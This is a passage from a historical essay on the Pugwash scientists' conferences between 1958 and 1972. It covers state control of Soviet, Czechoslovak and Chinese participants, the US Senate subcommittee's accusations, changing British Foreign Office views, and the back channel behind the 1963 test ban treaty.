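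The same concentration of power meant that Soviet scientists could do little when the leader disagreed with them. Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958, and Topchiev read out a friendly telegram from him at the opening of the conference in Austria that September. Some Western scientists took the telegram as proof that their Soviet colleagues only repeated the government's position. Topchiev told the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had. Ten days after the conference ended, Khrushchev resumed testing. Topchiev had no way to contest the decision outside the government, whereas Wiesner could take his case to Congress and the newspapers when he lost the argument over missile defence inside the US government.

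### Czechoslovakia before and after 1968

The Czechoslovak scientists answered to both their own Communist Party and the Soviet one. In July 1960 František Šorm, a biochemist and the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, received Russell's invitation to the Moscow conference and decided to ignore it. In Kraft and Sachse's volume, the Czech historian Doubravka Olšáková writes that the Soviets immediately went to the Czechoslovak party leadership, reversed the decision and then dictated which scientists should come.

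The Czechoslovak group soon became one of the most active in Eastern Europe, despite its unpromising start. The microbiologist Ivan Málek joined the Continuing Committee. In September 1964 the group hosted a conference at Karlovy Vary, which Henry Kissinger attended. Afterwards, the Czechoslovak delegates suggested setting up a peace research institute for Eastern Europe.

The party leaders thought they had gone too far. Under pressure from Moscow, they turned down the institute and refused to let Kissinger, Doty and another Harvard professor, Marshall Shulman, come to Prague in May 1965 to discuss international relations. Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech specialist in international affairs, warned the Academy that the Americans would probably take their ideas about Germany to Poland instead. He shrewdly appealed to his superiors' fear of losing influence rather than to the merits of free discussion.

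The scientists kept pressing the party, which eventually agreed to renew cooperation on European security. Šnejdárek took a leading part in a Pugwash study group on the subject. In May 1967 the group met in the Czechoslovak town of Mariánské Lázně and called for an early treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Another group, which also had Soviet members, met there to discuss the detection of biological weapons. Málek hoped to use this work to found an international institute for cell biology in Prague, but never succeeded.

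In August 1968 Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Pugwash met in Nice a few weeks later. The Soviets had ordered Šorm and Málek to stay in Prague, so they did not come. The only Czechoslovak at the Continuing Committee's meeting was Theodor Němec, secretary of the national group. He defended his country's reforms as peaceful and condemned armed intervention in the affairs of sovereign states.

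Thirteen months later, in October 1969, the Committee met at Sochi in the Soviet Union. Němec now asked his colleagues not to discuss Czechoslovakia as a separate item, since they could hardly do so without touching on its internal affairs. He said a discussion at that time would not help the country.

Olšáková also identifies Němec as a long-term agent of both Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence, and unlike Lüscher on Pavlichenko, she cites a state police file. This makes his speech at Nice surprising, because a Soviet agent would not be expected to denounce a Soviet invasion. He most likely followed whoever was in charge in Prague. Alexander Dubček, the leader of the reforms, was still head of the party in September 1968 but had lost the post by October 1969. If so, Němec's speeches at the two meetings reflected the political situation in Prague and are very weak evidence of his own views.

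The authorities then broke up the group. Málek had to retire from academic life, and a Polish scientist took his place on the Continuing Committee. Šnejdárek emigrated to France and became a professor at the Sorbonne. The state refused most of the other members permission to travel. Czechoslovakia still occasionally sent someone to a Pugwash meeting, but Olšáková finds no significant Czechoslovak activity after 1972.

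The paradox of state strength does not hold for Czechoslovakia after 1968. State-controlled scientists were useful to Pugwash while their rulers were willing to hear what they brought back, but the Czechoslovak leadership now wanted people who would bring back nothing new. Czechoslovakia was still represented at some Pugwash conferences, which made the exchange look healthier than it was.

### Zhou Peiyuan and the Chinese withdrawal

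China's participation in Pugwash depended for decades on Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University. He attended the first conference in 1957, was the only Chinese participant at the second and fourth, and led the delegation to Moscow in 1960. Gordon Barrett, a historian of modern China, writes in Kraft and Sachse's volume that foreign affairs officials selected, prepared and debriefed him. Zhou did not join the Communist Party until 1959, so officials relied on a non-member for the first conferences.

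The Chinese government ignored the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in 1955 but took part in Pugwash from 1957 because it thought the conferences had propaganda value. By 1960 it had begun to doubt this. Officials in Beijing complained that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash, which made it harder for China to influence than other international bodies. China was also starting its own nuclear weapons programme. In October 1960 Zhou himself supported the case against taking part in future, although Barrett suspects he was following the prevailing political line.

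Zhou led the delegation to Moscow the next month anyway, because China and the Soviet Union were falling out and Beijing wanted to keep up the appearance of cooperation a little longer. The other participants could not have known that he had already advised his government not to come back, and he was not able to tell them.

The American campaign against Cyrus Eaton further harmed Pugwash in Beijing, where officials liked his public criticism of American policy towards China. In 1962 they were still citing the efforts to push him aside as proof of "reactionary" American influence over Pugwash. Although the break with Eaton helped Pugwash in Washington, the harm it did in Beijing was probably not decisive, since Chinese officials had turned against the conferences before the break became public.

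No Chinese scientist attended a Pugwash conference for the next twenty-five years. Participants therefore had no Chinese colleague at the meetings to ask about China's first atomic bomb test, in October 1964, or about the missile defence against Chinese missiles that the United States announced in 1967.

### Approaches through Ghana and Geneva

The Continuing Committee kept sending invitations, but the Chinese did not answer them. Some of the Committee's friends tried less formal routes. Dorothy Hodgkin, a British chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1964, had visited China in 1959 and had good contacts there. Her husband worked in Ghana, where she got to know Huang Hua, the Chinese ambassador. In 1965 she and Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at MIT, planned a small meeting in Accra with Chinese scientists. The Ghana Academy of Sciences would host it, and the organisers would not use the name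 Pugwash.

The meeting was due in early 1966, but in February soldiers overthrew the Ghanaian president, Kwame Nkrumah, and Ghana's relations with China soon collapsed. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed in any case. The Americans wanted to talk about Vietnam and the Chinese bomb, and Chinese officials would easily have recognised the people behind the invitation.

The Cultural Revolution then cut most contact between Chinese scientists and foreigners. Zhou came through it better than many academics, but he was not safe. In 1972 he wrote an article in favour of reforms in research and teaching, which the premier, Zhou Enlai, supported. Radicals at the *People's Daily* blocked it, and they attacked him repeatedly after a less important newspaper published it that October. In February 1977 Hodgkin, by then the president of Pugwash, invited him to that year's conference. He replied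 that he was busy repairing the damage the radicals had done to education and could not go abroad that year. Officials would have checked any letter he sent to a foreigner, so Hodgkin could not tell how much of the answer was his own.

In February 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Moisei Markov, the physicist who now chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, urged Pugwash's leaders to appeal to the Chinese government. He added that the ideology of China's leaders "utterly contradicts the goals and ideas" of the movement. Hodgkin and her colleagues did not want to take sides between Moscow and Beijing, and instead proposed a meeting in London with scientists from China, Vietnam, the Soviet Union and the United States. The Vietnamese ambassador in Paris wanted Chinese troops to leave first, Zhou would discuss only Vietnam's own invasion of Cambodia, and the meeting did not take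 place.

Zhou was more forthcoming in person. That July he visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and Martin Kaplan, the Secretary General of Pugwash, arranged to run into him in the canteen. Zhou drew Kaplan aside, ostensibly to apologise for having no time to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. Zhou said that a Chinese return would at present cause great difficulties for Pugwash and the host country, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences. He also warned that Chinese scientists were unlikely to attend small meetings on a particular dispute, the kind Pugwash had been proposing since 1965.

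The canteen conversation is some of the best evidence that a scientist under tight control could still be worth talking to, since Kaplan learned more in a few minutes than Pugwash had from years of letters. Zhou's daughter later recalled that her father was disappointed to have missed Kaplan on a trip to Italy the month before, which suggests that he cared about Pugwash for his own reasons. But Zhou was too optimistic about the date. The Canadian hosts of the 1981 conference offered to pay for hotels and meals, and Kaplan sent a warm invitation, but no Chinese scientist came.

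### The return in 1985

China returned to Pugwash in July 1985, at a conference in Campinas, Brazil. By then it was repairing relations with the Soviet Union and preparing for the United Nations' International Year of Peace. In June it had set up the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, with Zhou, then in his eighties, as its first president. He was also a vice-chairman of the national political advisory body, so he had better access to political leaders than almost anyone else at Pugwash.

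The Chinese government had chosen the delegation carefully. Zhou brought Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had worked on the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and Zhu Shanqing, from an organisation with ties to the party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Zhou gave one of the speeches for the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and used it mostly to present Chinese policy, much as Topchiev might have presented Soviet policy in 1958. He described China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, its negotiations with Britain over Hong Kong and its plan to demobilise a million soldiers.

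Pugwash nevertheless welcomed the Chinese warmly, and Zhou accepted a seat on its Council. This time the Chinese stayed in Pugwash, and they held a symposium on security in Asia and the Pacific in 1988 and the annual conference in Beijing in 1991. By the end of the 1980s, the association that Zhou had headed was regularly discussing arms control with foreign groups, including the US National Academy of Sciences. The state still chose the Chinese participants, as it had in 1957, but it now wanted the discussions to continue.

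## The US Senate's accusations and Western governments' suspicions, 1958–1965

By 1961, US Senate investigators had correctly concluded that the Soviet state chose the scientists it sent to Pugwash. They also believed, on much less evidence, that the Americans at the conferences did not understand this.

*Pugwash Conferences* (1961) is a 139-page staff analysis by investigators for the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which had questioned Linus Pauling about his petition the year before. It came out on 28 May, and the government sold it to the public for 40 cents. James Eastland of Mississippi chaired the subcommittee, but Thomas Dodd of Connecticut promoted the report. Paul Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, calls it the Dodd report and Dodd the chairman.

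Rubinson writes that Dodd's only sources were favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, the American communist newspaper. These were poor evidence of what happened in closed sessions, because communist editors had their own reasons to present eminent scientists as allies. But some of the charges concerned publicly known facts. Frédéric Joliot-Curie had never hidden his party membership, and Cyrus Eaton had accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at a public ceremony.

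The staff drew fifteen conclusions, which the Federation of American Scientists printed in full in its newsletter. They concern the conferences' origins, funding, secrecy, Soviet delegates and American participants.

### Origins and money

The staff wrote, correctly, that the conferences' founders included supporters of communist causes, one of them a leading French communist. Bertrand Russell privately confirmed Joliot-Curie's role that June. According to McMaster University's summaries of his letters, Russell told Joseph Rotblat that Joliot-Curie's insistence had helped persuade him to support the idea of a conference. The Senate staff were more accurate on this point than the American members of the Continuing Committee, who had left Joliot-Curie out of their letter to the newspapers in 1960.

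The staff also accused some of the sponsors of sustained hostility to the United States. Eaton had compared American surveillance with the Gestapo's, and Russell had said in a speech in Birmingham that Kennedy and Macmillan, the British prime minister, were worse than Hitler. When Rotblat asked about the remark, Russell explained that it came from an unscripted ending to the speech. But Russell's hostility to Washington was hardly sustained, since in the late 1940s he had wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war.

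The staff concluded that Eaton's money had made the conferences possible, but by then this was about half true. He had paid for three of the first five. However, the American committee members stated in a 1960 letter, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, that they had asked him only for secretarial help with the fourth and had declined even that for the sixth, in Moscow.

The staff's report was hostile, but strikingly, they did not claim in any of its fifteen conclusions that Moscow had paid for Pugwash. The World Peace Council counted as a front organisation largely because of its Soviet money, and nobody has found a similar subsidy for the early Pugwash conferences. The staff came closest to such a claim when they complained that the Soviet government had given flattering honours to Eaton and some of the American scientists. Eaton's prize showed that Moscow was pleased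 with him, but he had paid for the conferences before he received it.

### The Soviet delegates

The staff were most accurate about the Soviet side. They wrote that the Soviet government had approved the conferences and that the Academy of Sciences, which was under party discipline, had chosen the delegates. The Moscow archives have since confirmed this and shown that the party's control went further. The staff also wrote that the delegates included senior, disciplined party members who wanted to lead the discussion ideologically, discredit American nuclear policy and put pressure on Washington, which is a fair description of Aleksandr Topchiev's instructions for 1958.

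It describes what the delegates achieved less accurately. The Vienna Declaration of that year did not help the Soviet campaign for a ban, and the Americans argued with their hosts in Moscow. The staff noted that the communist press had reported the conferences sympathetically, but this was to be expected because the party had ordered the Soviet coverage.

The charge that delegates made strong efforts to enforce unanimity does not hold up well. Leo Szilard had refused to sign the first conference's statement and abstained on the Vienna Declaration. The Moscow conference of December 1960 passed its statement with three abstentions, and the staff acknowledged that the charge might not apply to that conference. This was a large exception, because Moscow was then the most recent conference and the one where Soviet hosts had the best chance to put pressure on their guests. If they did not enforce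 unanimity there, it is hard to see why anyone should have worried about the next meeting. When five Americans declined to join a resolution at a later conference, the complaint came from Pauling, a fellow American.

The staff went further and claimed that the Soviet delegates wanted American scientists to accept a discipline that ranked above their duty to their own government. There is no sign that any American did. After the second conference, at Lac Beauport in 1958, Jerome Wiesner promptly told President Eisenhower and his science advisers that a test ban would not endanger the country. A senator could disagree with that advice, but giving it was consistent with Wiesner's duty to his government.

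The staff also warned that Pugwash had admitted delegations from communist countries that the United States did not recognise, such as China. Chinese scientists had attended, but Beijing had stopped sending them by the time the report came out.

### Secrecy and American innocence

The staff complained of a "veil of secrecy" and pointed out that Khrushchev had received the full proceedings while the American public had not. Both statements were correct, but Khrushchev had not been favoured, as they implied. Eaton's office had sent the proceedings to heads of government in general. The complaint was still reasonable, because Americans could not read what their own scientists had said about the country's defences, while the Soviet leader could. The organisers answered that people spoke more freely in private, but this did little to help Americans who wanted to know what had been said.

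The staff's weakest conclusions were about the Americans. The staff claimed that the American participants attended only as individual scientists, had far less political and military experience than the Soviet delegates, and generally did not clearly understand how the Soviet Academy was related to the Communist Party. They also claimed that the tone of the conferences, set by Russell and the Soviet delegation, tended to weaken the Americans' will to resist Soviet aggression.

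Eugene Rabinowitch, the main American organiser, was born in Russia and often interpreted for the Soviet scientists. He knew about the Communist Party before the Senate report. Wiesner was on the President's Science Advisory Committee and was working in the White House by the time the report came out. The American members of the Continuing Committee had spent years trying to distance themselves from Eaton because they knew that closeness to Moscow looked bad.

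Rabinowitch gave the staff's argument some support in a later book, writing that the detachment people learn from science helps them avoid the errors of partisanship. This was optimistic, since some of his colleagues arrived with twelve pages of instructions. But believing that scientists can talk sensibly is very different from losing the will to resist aggression, and there seems to be no evidence of any such loss.

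### Dodd's campaign and the scientists' replies

The report came out a week before Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna. Eaton thought the senators had chosen the date to anger Khrushchev, though he offered no proof. Dodd repeated the charges on television in Cleveland, Eaton's home city, on 17 June. On 8 August he told the Senate that Western participants should know how communists had tried to shape the conferences. This was sensible advice that a scientist could have followed and still attended. In September Dodd got permission to print 6,000 more copies of the report.

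Eaton protested loudly, writing to Wiesner and other officials and scientists and sending Russell press criticism of Dodd, including a Toronto editorial called "Bigoted and Benighted". Some Canadians were indignant that a foreign legislature had investigated meetings held in their country, and someone raised the matter in the House of Commons in Ottawa. But Eaton was poorly placed to defend Pugwash, because it was accused of depending on him.

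The Continuing Committee was much quieter. On 12 June Rotblat sent its members a list of questions about how to respond. At the end of October Betty Royon, Eaton's assistant, warned Russell that people would keep accepting the report as "fair and factual" until those associated with the conferences challenged it. She was not neutral, since the committee had removed her as secretary the year before, but she had a point. Rubinson finds that the leading American Pugwashites dismissed Dodd's attack.

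Rotblat was also worried about Eric Burhop, who had written his own history of Pugwash for the journal of the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Burhop gave the Federation most of the credit, and Russell, who was ill, had let him quote from his 1955 correspondence with Joliot-Curie. Rotblat told Russell that the article was strongly biased and would "only add ammunition to our 'friends' in the U.S. Senate". Russell agreed that Burhop should have described him as welcoming help from individual members of the Federation, not from the Federation itself.

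The correction was fair, but Rotblat was objecting partly to the timing, and Burhop's account was right about something the committee's public version left out. A full history would have embarrassed the committee somewhat in 1961, but it would also have let the scientists say they had nothing to hide about the origins, which they could not quite say without one.

Dodd's report did little immediate harm, because Kennedy valued scientific advice and had just hired Wiesner. Senators renewed the attack in 1963, during hearings on the treaty to ban most nuclear tests. They said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their country was planning tests. The Soviet Union had resumed testing nine months after that conference, so the senators had grounds for complaint, but there is no evidence that the scientists knew of the plans. Topchiev had apparently been caught unawares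 in the same way in 1958. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, defended the treaty by saying that it was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". This was politically wise, but somewhat discouraging for people who had gone to Pugwash to build trust.

The staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, a 107-page review of the movement as of October 1964 and of Soviet attempts to influence its work on disarmament. Duane Thorin's book *The Pugwash Movement and U.S. Arms Policy* followed in 1965. By then former participants had served in the White House, and as Thorin's title suggests, a critic could now question the movement's influence on American policy as well as Soviet influence on the movement.

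### Johnson and the State Department

Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, and Lyndon Johnson did so once, for the meeting in India in early 1964. That September Wiesner and Paul Doty cabled from Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia asking for another message. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of a repeated official blessing. A State Department official had warned him that a message might hurt the president in an election year because of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

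Rubinson doubts that Johnson had much to fear, since he finds no comments on Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964. But the Senate staff's second report is dated the month after the cable, so the official may well have known that something was coming. Johnson did fear Dodd, and said in 1965 that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism. He also disliked scientists advising him on foreign policy, so he might have been cool towards Pugwash even if Dodd had never mentioned it.

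The State Department had a more specific complaint. After the Karlovy Vary conference, the Continuing Committee announced that one working group had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. In December Llewellyn Thompson, a senior diplomat who specialised in Soviet affairs, told Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who ran the American group, that the conference had been a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies".

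Feld's colleagues disagreed about how to answer. Bentley Glass thought American officials overestimated support for the plan at home, and that American scientists' dislike of it could be explained without Soviet trickery. Franklin Long admitted the statement was "rather hard on the American position" but did not think this was serious. Alvin Weinberg, another physicist, partly sided with Thompson. He recalled a conference at which the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully" pressed their views and insisted on their wording. Weinberg also thought Pugwash was most useful for trying out ideas that the State Department was still discussing informally, and that it could not do this if the department lost interest.

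Feld told Thompson to stop seeing Pugwash almost entirely as part of a propaganda duel. The Soviets might gain a little propaganda, he wrote, but talking to some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe was worth it. It was a good argument, probably the best any of the scientists made. Its weakness was that Feld was asking the government to accept a public disadvantage in return for private benefits that Thompson had to take largely on trust.

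At the next conference, in Venice in April 1965, Feld took a more "establishment" line than he would have liked because he thought Washington was treating the meeting as a test. Thompson was still dissatisfied, and wrote that the government would probably lose sympathy for the conferences unless they stopped issuing statements or made them more balanced. The Americans did not silence their Soviet colleagues. Doing so would almost certainly have given Washington the kind of control that Dodd had accused Moscow of having.

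### Foundations and reluctant participants

American Pugwash was short of money throughout these years. In 1963 its leaders thought they needed $50,000 a year, but in most years they managed on about half that. Feld approached about thirty foundations in 1963, hoping to raise $200,000 in all. He counted fifteen as "flops", and foundations later rejected seven of the nine applications that were still open.

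The foundations gave ordinary reasons for refusing, so Dodd may not have been to blame. One had already committed its funds, another did not make grants of that type, and the Rockefeller Foundation said it did not support conferences. These may have been polite excuses. Harrison Brown, who had helped found the American group, thought in 1964 that the larger foundations were "jittery and reluctant to help". Feld, who wrote the applications, gave a different explanation a year later, that most of the old supporters were now spending their money on civil rights.

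The clearest case of political pressure came from the Ford Foundation. After the Moscow conference, its representatives apparently told the American committee that it would get money if it replaced its leadership with more "reliable" people, such as Doty. This account comes from Rabinowitch, the man they wanted to replace, who told it some years later. The committee kept its leaders, and Ford paid for the 1961 meetings in Vermont anyway. Ford then funded others for a time, but by 1965 and 1966 it was again giving Pugwash substantial sums, at one point about $20,000 a year.

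Suspicion of Pugwash probably did most of its financial damage through the break with Eaton. The Americans gave up a rich donor to look respectable, and other donors did not make up the loss. In 1964 the Americans sent the London office $3,900 of the $8,000 they had hoped to contribute. The Soviet Academy sent $3,000 in Western currency and 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not spend. By 1967 the Americans had gone back to Eaton to ask for $10,000.

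That year newspapers revealed that the CIA had secretly financed many American organisations through foundations. Feld was relieved to find that these foundations were among those that had turned him down, and joked that the agency must have thought Pugwash "either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support". Rabinowitch was a little less certain, because he remembered that Pugwash might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, which had passed on CIA money, though perhaps only after that grant.

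There is less evidence about scientists who stayed away. Sixty-six members of the US National Academy of Sciences answered an early survey by Rabinowitch, and thirteen of them opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. Only a fifth of the Western scientists to whom Rotblat sent a questionnaire answered it, so he sent the British scientists another to ask why. Of those who replied, 48 per cent supported Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and the rest were indifferent. Some 17.5 per cent had ignored the first questionnaire because they did not want to be involved in anything political, and 18 per cent had lost it.

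These surveys came before Dodd's report, so they show that many scientists were already uneasy, but not how many more the Senate frightened off.

### The British Foreign Office changes its mind

British officials at first had much the same suspicions as Dodd but kept them private. Lawrence Wittner, a historian who has read the once-secret files, describes this in History News Network's *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat*. American intelligence had already accused Rotblat of spying for the Soviet Union when he left the American bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no bomb. The charge was baseless, and the Americans eventually dropped it.

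In 1958 the Foreign Office believed that communists wanted to use the Lac Beauport conference to win support for a ban on nuclear weapons. The Soviet directives show that it was largely right about this aim. Officials at first planned to encourage scepticism about the meeting. But when Rotblat asked John Cockcroft, a physicist on Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, to suggest participants, Cockcroft and the Foreign Office used the opportunity to send someone who firmly supported the government's position. A diplomat reported that the conference had gone "not too unsuccessfully from our point of view".

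Officials were still nervous about the next conference, in Austria, partly because Russell and Rotblat were organising it. They considered the conferences little better than "Communist front gatherings". But when Rotblat invited Cockcroft to join an advisory body for British Pugwash, the Foreign Office told Cockcroft to accept so that he could help prevent the Soviets from exploiting it. In 1960 the Foreign Office first advised him against attending the Moscow conference, then changed its mind and urged him to recruit more politically reliable scientists to go.

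By then the Foreign Office wanted more than a few friendly participants. One official hoped that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, would take over as sponsor, leading to "the winding up of the present Pugwash Committee". The plan would have brought Britain closer to the Soviet arrangement, with a national academy in charge and the government advising on who should go. It failed, largely because Rotblat would not cooperate. In October 1963 an official still complained that it was difficult to get him "to pay any attention to what we think".

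Rotblat's resistance to London is some of the best evidence that Pugwash was not a front for anybody. He had also persuaded the Continuing Committee to turn down the Soviet disarmament congress in 1960, which makes it harder to argue that he resisted London because he sympathised with Moscow.

The Foreign Office came to like the conferences but did not gain control of them. In January 1962 a defence official called Pugwash "now a very respectable organization". When the Home Office objected that it was still "a dirty word", the Foreign Office replied that Pugwash had official blessing. One official said that the meetings helped to educate Soviet experts, that the British might pick up useful ideas from their own scientists, and that such a conference might conceivably prepare the way for a breakthrough. He did not expect the scientists to suggest anything embarrassing.

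Wittner convincingly links the change to the government's growing interest in arms control. Soviet delegates were still coming with instructions in 1962, and Russell was even more of a nuisance to the government than before. But British ministers, who had earlier opposed a test ban, now wanted one, and they began to see meetings that had looked like Soviet propaganda as useful.

In 1964, the year after the test ban treaty, the British government made Rotblat a Commander of the Order of the British Empire for organising the conferences. Wittner takes this as a sign that officials had no doubt about Pugwash's part in the treaty. He may be right, though governments also give such honours for long service. The US government, by contrast, was distancing itself from Pugwash. A few months after the award, the Foreign Office learned that the State Department sent no official representative to the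 conferences, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting", but discreetly briefed the Americans who went.

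## Western government insiders and the back channel, 1960–1972

Jerome Wiesner, a professor at MIT, and Walt Rostow, an MIT economic historian, attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960. A few weeks later, both were working in the White House. John F. Kennedy had won the election shortly before the conference opened, so the Soviet scientists could talk to two of his future advisers before he took office. Kraft (2022), in *From Dissent to Diplomacy*, calls the meeting a breakthrough in dialogue between East and West.

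Wiesner reported to the State Department afterwards that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban, according to Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's volume. In 1987 he wrote that the "good rapport with Soviet scientists" he had developed at Pugwash meetings had helped him greatly in working for a ban. The Soviet side was pleased too, though Evgenii Fedorov complained in the newspaper *Izvestiya* that the American press had called the conference "some sly maneuver of the Soviet Government".

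Pugwash had got much less from the previous administration. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch visited George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, who wrote in his diary that he had received "a hard sell of the Pugwash conferences". Kistiakowsky told Rabinowitch he was not at all sure of their value.

Wiesner and Rostow did not owe their new jobs to Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists both men as members of a Harvard–MIT arms control seminar that met around 1960, along with Paul Doty, Henry Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling and McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser. The members would have had friends in the White House even without Pugwash, but Pugwash gave them Soviet acquaintances, which the seminar could not. Friends in the White House did not always help, and in 1964 Bundy refused Doty and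 Wiesner a presidential greeting.

### Why both sides distrusted insiders

Pugwash's leaders wanted insiders, meaning participants who also advised or worked for a government. Kraft and Sachse write that senior American and British members tried to send scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to the establishment. This made Pugwash's claim of neutrality easier to believe, and it might also give the group access to government.

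The same ties made people on both sides wonder whom men like Wiesner spoke for. John Cockcroft was in a similar position in Britain, since the Foreign Office had told him to join British Pugwash's advisory body. Soviet colleagues would have been right to suspect that he was doing his government's work, but his connection to the government was also why anything they told him might reach a minister.

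Officials considered using the conferences to spread their own views. Before the Dubrovnik meeting of September 1963, the Foreign Office asked the British embassy in Washington which Americans were going and whether the US government intended to plant official views at the meeting. The embassy replied that the Americans were taking a "very relaxed" attitude and hoped the scientists would stick to "non-controversial subjects", such as development in poor countries, although Pugwash existed to discuss nuclear weapons.

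Some people in Pugwash suspected the American government more than the Soviet one. In 1962 Wayland Young, the publicity officer, asked whether a Pugwash journal would be more open to political pressure if an American company published it. In 1966 Cyrus Eaton complained that an "aggressively anti-communist" group was gaining influence at the conferences, and he linked some of its members to the CIA. Linus Pauling claimed, without evidence, that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the CIA in 1961.

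After newspapers exposed the CIA's secret funding of other organisations in 1967, the American Pugwash leaders checked their guest lists. Alexander Rich, a biophysicist at MIT, recalled that they had once turned away a man who was "reported to be 100% subsidized by the C.I.A." Bernard Feld, who ran the American group, assured Joseph Rotblat that they were keeping the list "clean". He also wrote that he would be "vastly disturbed" if anyone began to use Pugwash as a front for official policy. The next year the economist Jeremy Stone wrote to Feld to deny a rumour that he worked for the agency, and Feld said he had never doubted him.

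Rubinson finds that the American leaders took the charge of working for the CIA much more seriously than the charge of helping Moscow. European and Soviet colleagues might have believed the CIA charge and stopped talking to them. The Moscow charge was the one that lost them support in Washington, but they had heard it for years from people who would never attend a conference.

Harrison Brown and Frederick Seitz, who were prominent in both Pugwash and the National Academy of Sciences, wanted the Academy to have some influence over how American participants behaved politically. Rabinowitch was confident that the Academy would have little success, for example in keeping out opponents of the Vietnam War.

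### The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group

The State Department banned bilateral contacts between arms-control advisers and Soviet scientists. Evangelista and colleagues write that it wanted to limit the scientists' independence. It probably also worried that a Soviet listener might mistake an adviser's guess for an American offer, since the advisers' agency worked on official negotiations.

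The scientists still got their bilateral channel, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces it to a proposal at the 1960 Moscow conference, though Leo Szilard had suggested something very similar two years earlier. It was an offshoot of Pugwash with members from only two countries. It could spend days on missiles without having to deal with Germany, Vietnam or the host government's views, and it did not have to agree on a declaration for the press.

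Washington clearly preferred this. In December 1967 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, told Rabinowitch that the Continuing Committee's statement from that year's conference at Ronneby, Sweden, was "one-sided". Kohler understood that the Americans saw it as "bacon" for the Soviet delegates to bring home, but he asked them to give up the "ancillary propaganda exercise". But that same month, officials from his department met the study group before it left for Moscow.

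Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, had suggested a compromise that September. He warned the American leaders that Pugwash would lose "all of its value to everybody" if people came to see it only as a communist front. He wanted them to talk frankly to the Soviets about this risk and to confine the speeches against American policy to one plenary session, leaving the working groups free for serious discussion. It was a sensible plan, but there is little sign that anyone carried it out.

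The study group had its own drawbacks. It included no British, Polish or Indian scientists, although their countries would also suffer in a nuclear war, and the public knew even less about the group than about Pugwash.

### Black boxes and the test ban of 1963

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences dealt with some aspect of a nuclear test ban. The hardest technical problem was detecting underground tests. A bomb that explodes in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can pick up, but one that explodes deep underground may look like a small earthquake on a distant seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

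According to British Pugwash, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in 1962 worked out a partial solution: sealed boxes of instruments, soon known as "black boxes", that would record tremors automatically. A country could host one without admitting foreign staff to run it, and the seal would make the records hard to tamper with. With better records from nearby, scientists could explain more of the tremors, so fewer inspectors would have to travel.

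Khrushchev took up the idea in December 1962, when he wrote to Kennedy offering sites for three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. He thought this would satisfy Washington because, by the Soviet account, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it. The American government had been asking for eight to ten and later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not raise his offer, and he felt that the Americans had misled him.

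The quarrel makes the State Department's ban on contacts by its advisers look more reasonable. If a private remark by an experienced negotiator could cause so much trouble, a scientist's remark over dinner might have done the same. But Dean was a diplomat, so keeping scientists away from the Soviets would not have prevented this misunderstanding.

The two governments and Britain avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed in August 1963. It banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so it required no black boxes or inspectors.

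British Pugwash still credits the 1962 meeting, and the international discussions that followed it, with influencing the treaty. The meeting may have helped by keeping both governments interested in a ban, but not by solving the inspection problem, which nobody solved. Of the Pugwash proposals from these years, the black box is the easiest to trace to a head of government, but the treaty did not use it.

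The other evidence depends mainly on Wiesner. Documents show that he reported to Washington after Pugwash meetings from 1958 onwards, and his job gave him ample opportunity to press for a ban. Carl Kaysen, who worked in Kennedy's White House, said in 2005 that Wiesner had been "a driving force" on the negotiations. But Kaysen was speaking more than forty years later, and he was describing Wiesner's energy more than anything Wiesner had learned at Pugwash. Wiesner himself connected Pugwash to the negotiations in a 1987 letter, but the passage that Rubinson quotes mentions no particular conversation, and Wiesner may have been generous in recalling old friendships.

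Other people and events also pushed the two governments towards a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. The historian Allen Pietrobon argues for the influence of Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders without relying on Pugwash. Rubinson concludes that Pugwash scientists played an active role in bringing the treaty about, and that their influence in Washington peaked around that time. That seems fair for Wiesner, who had direct access to the president, but the influence of the conferences themselves is harder to show.

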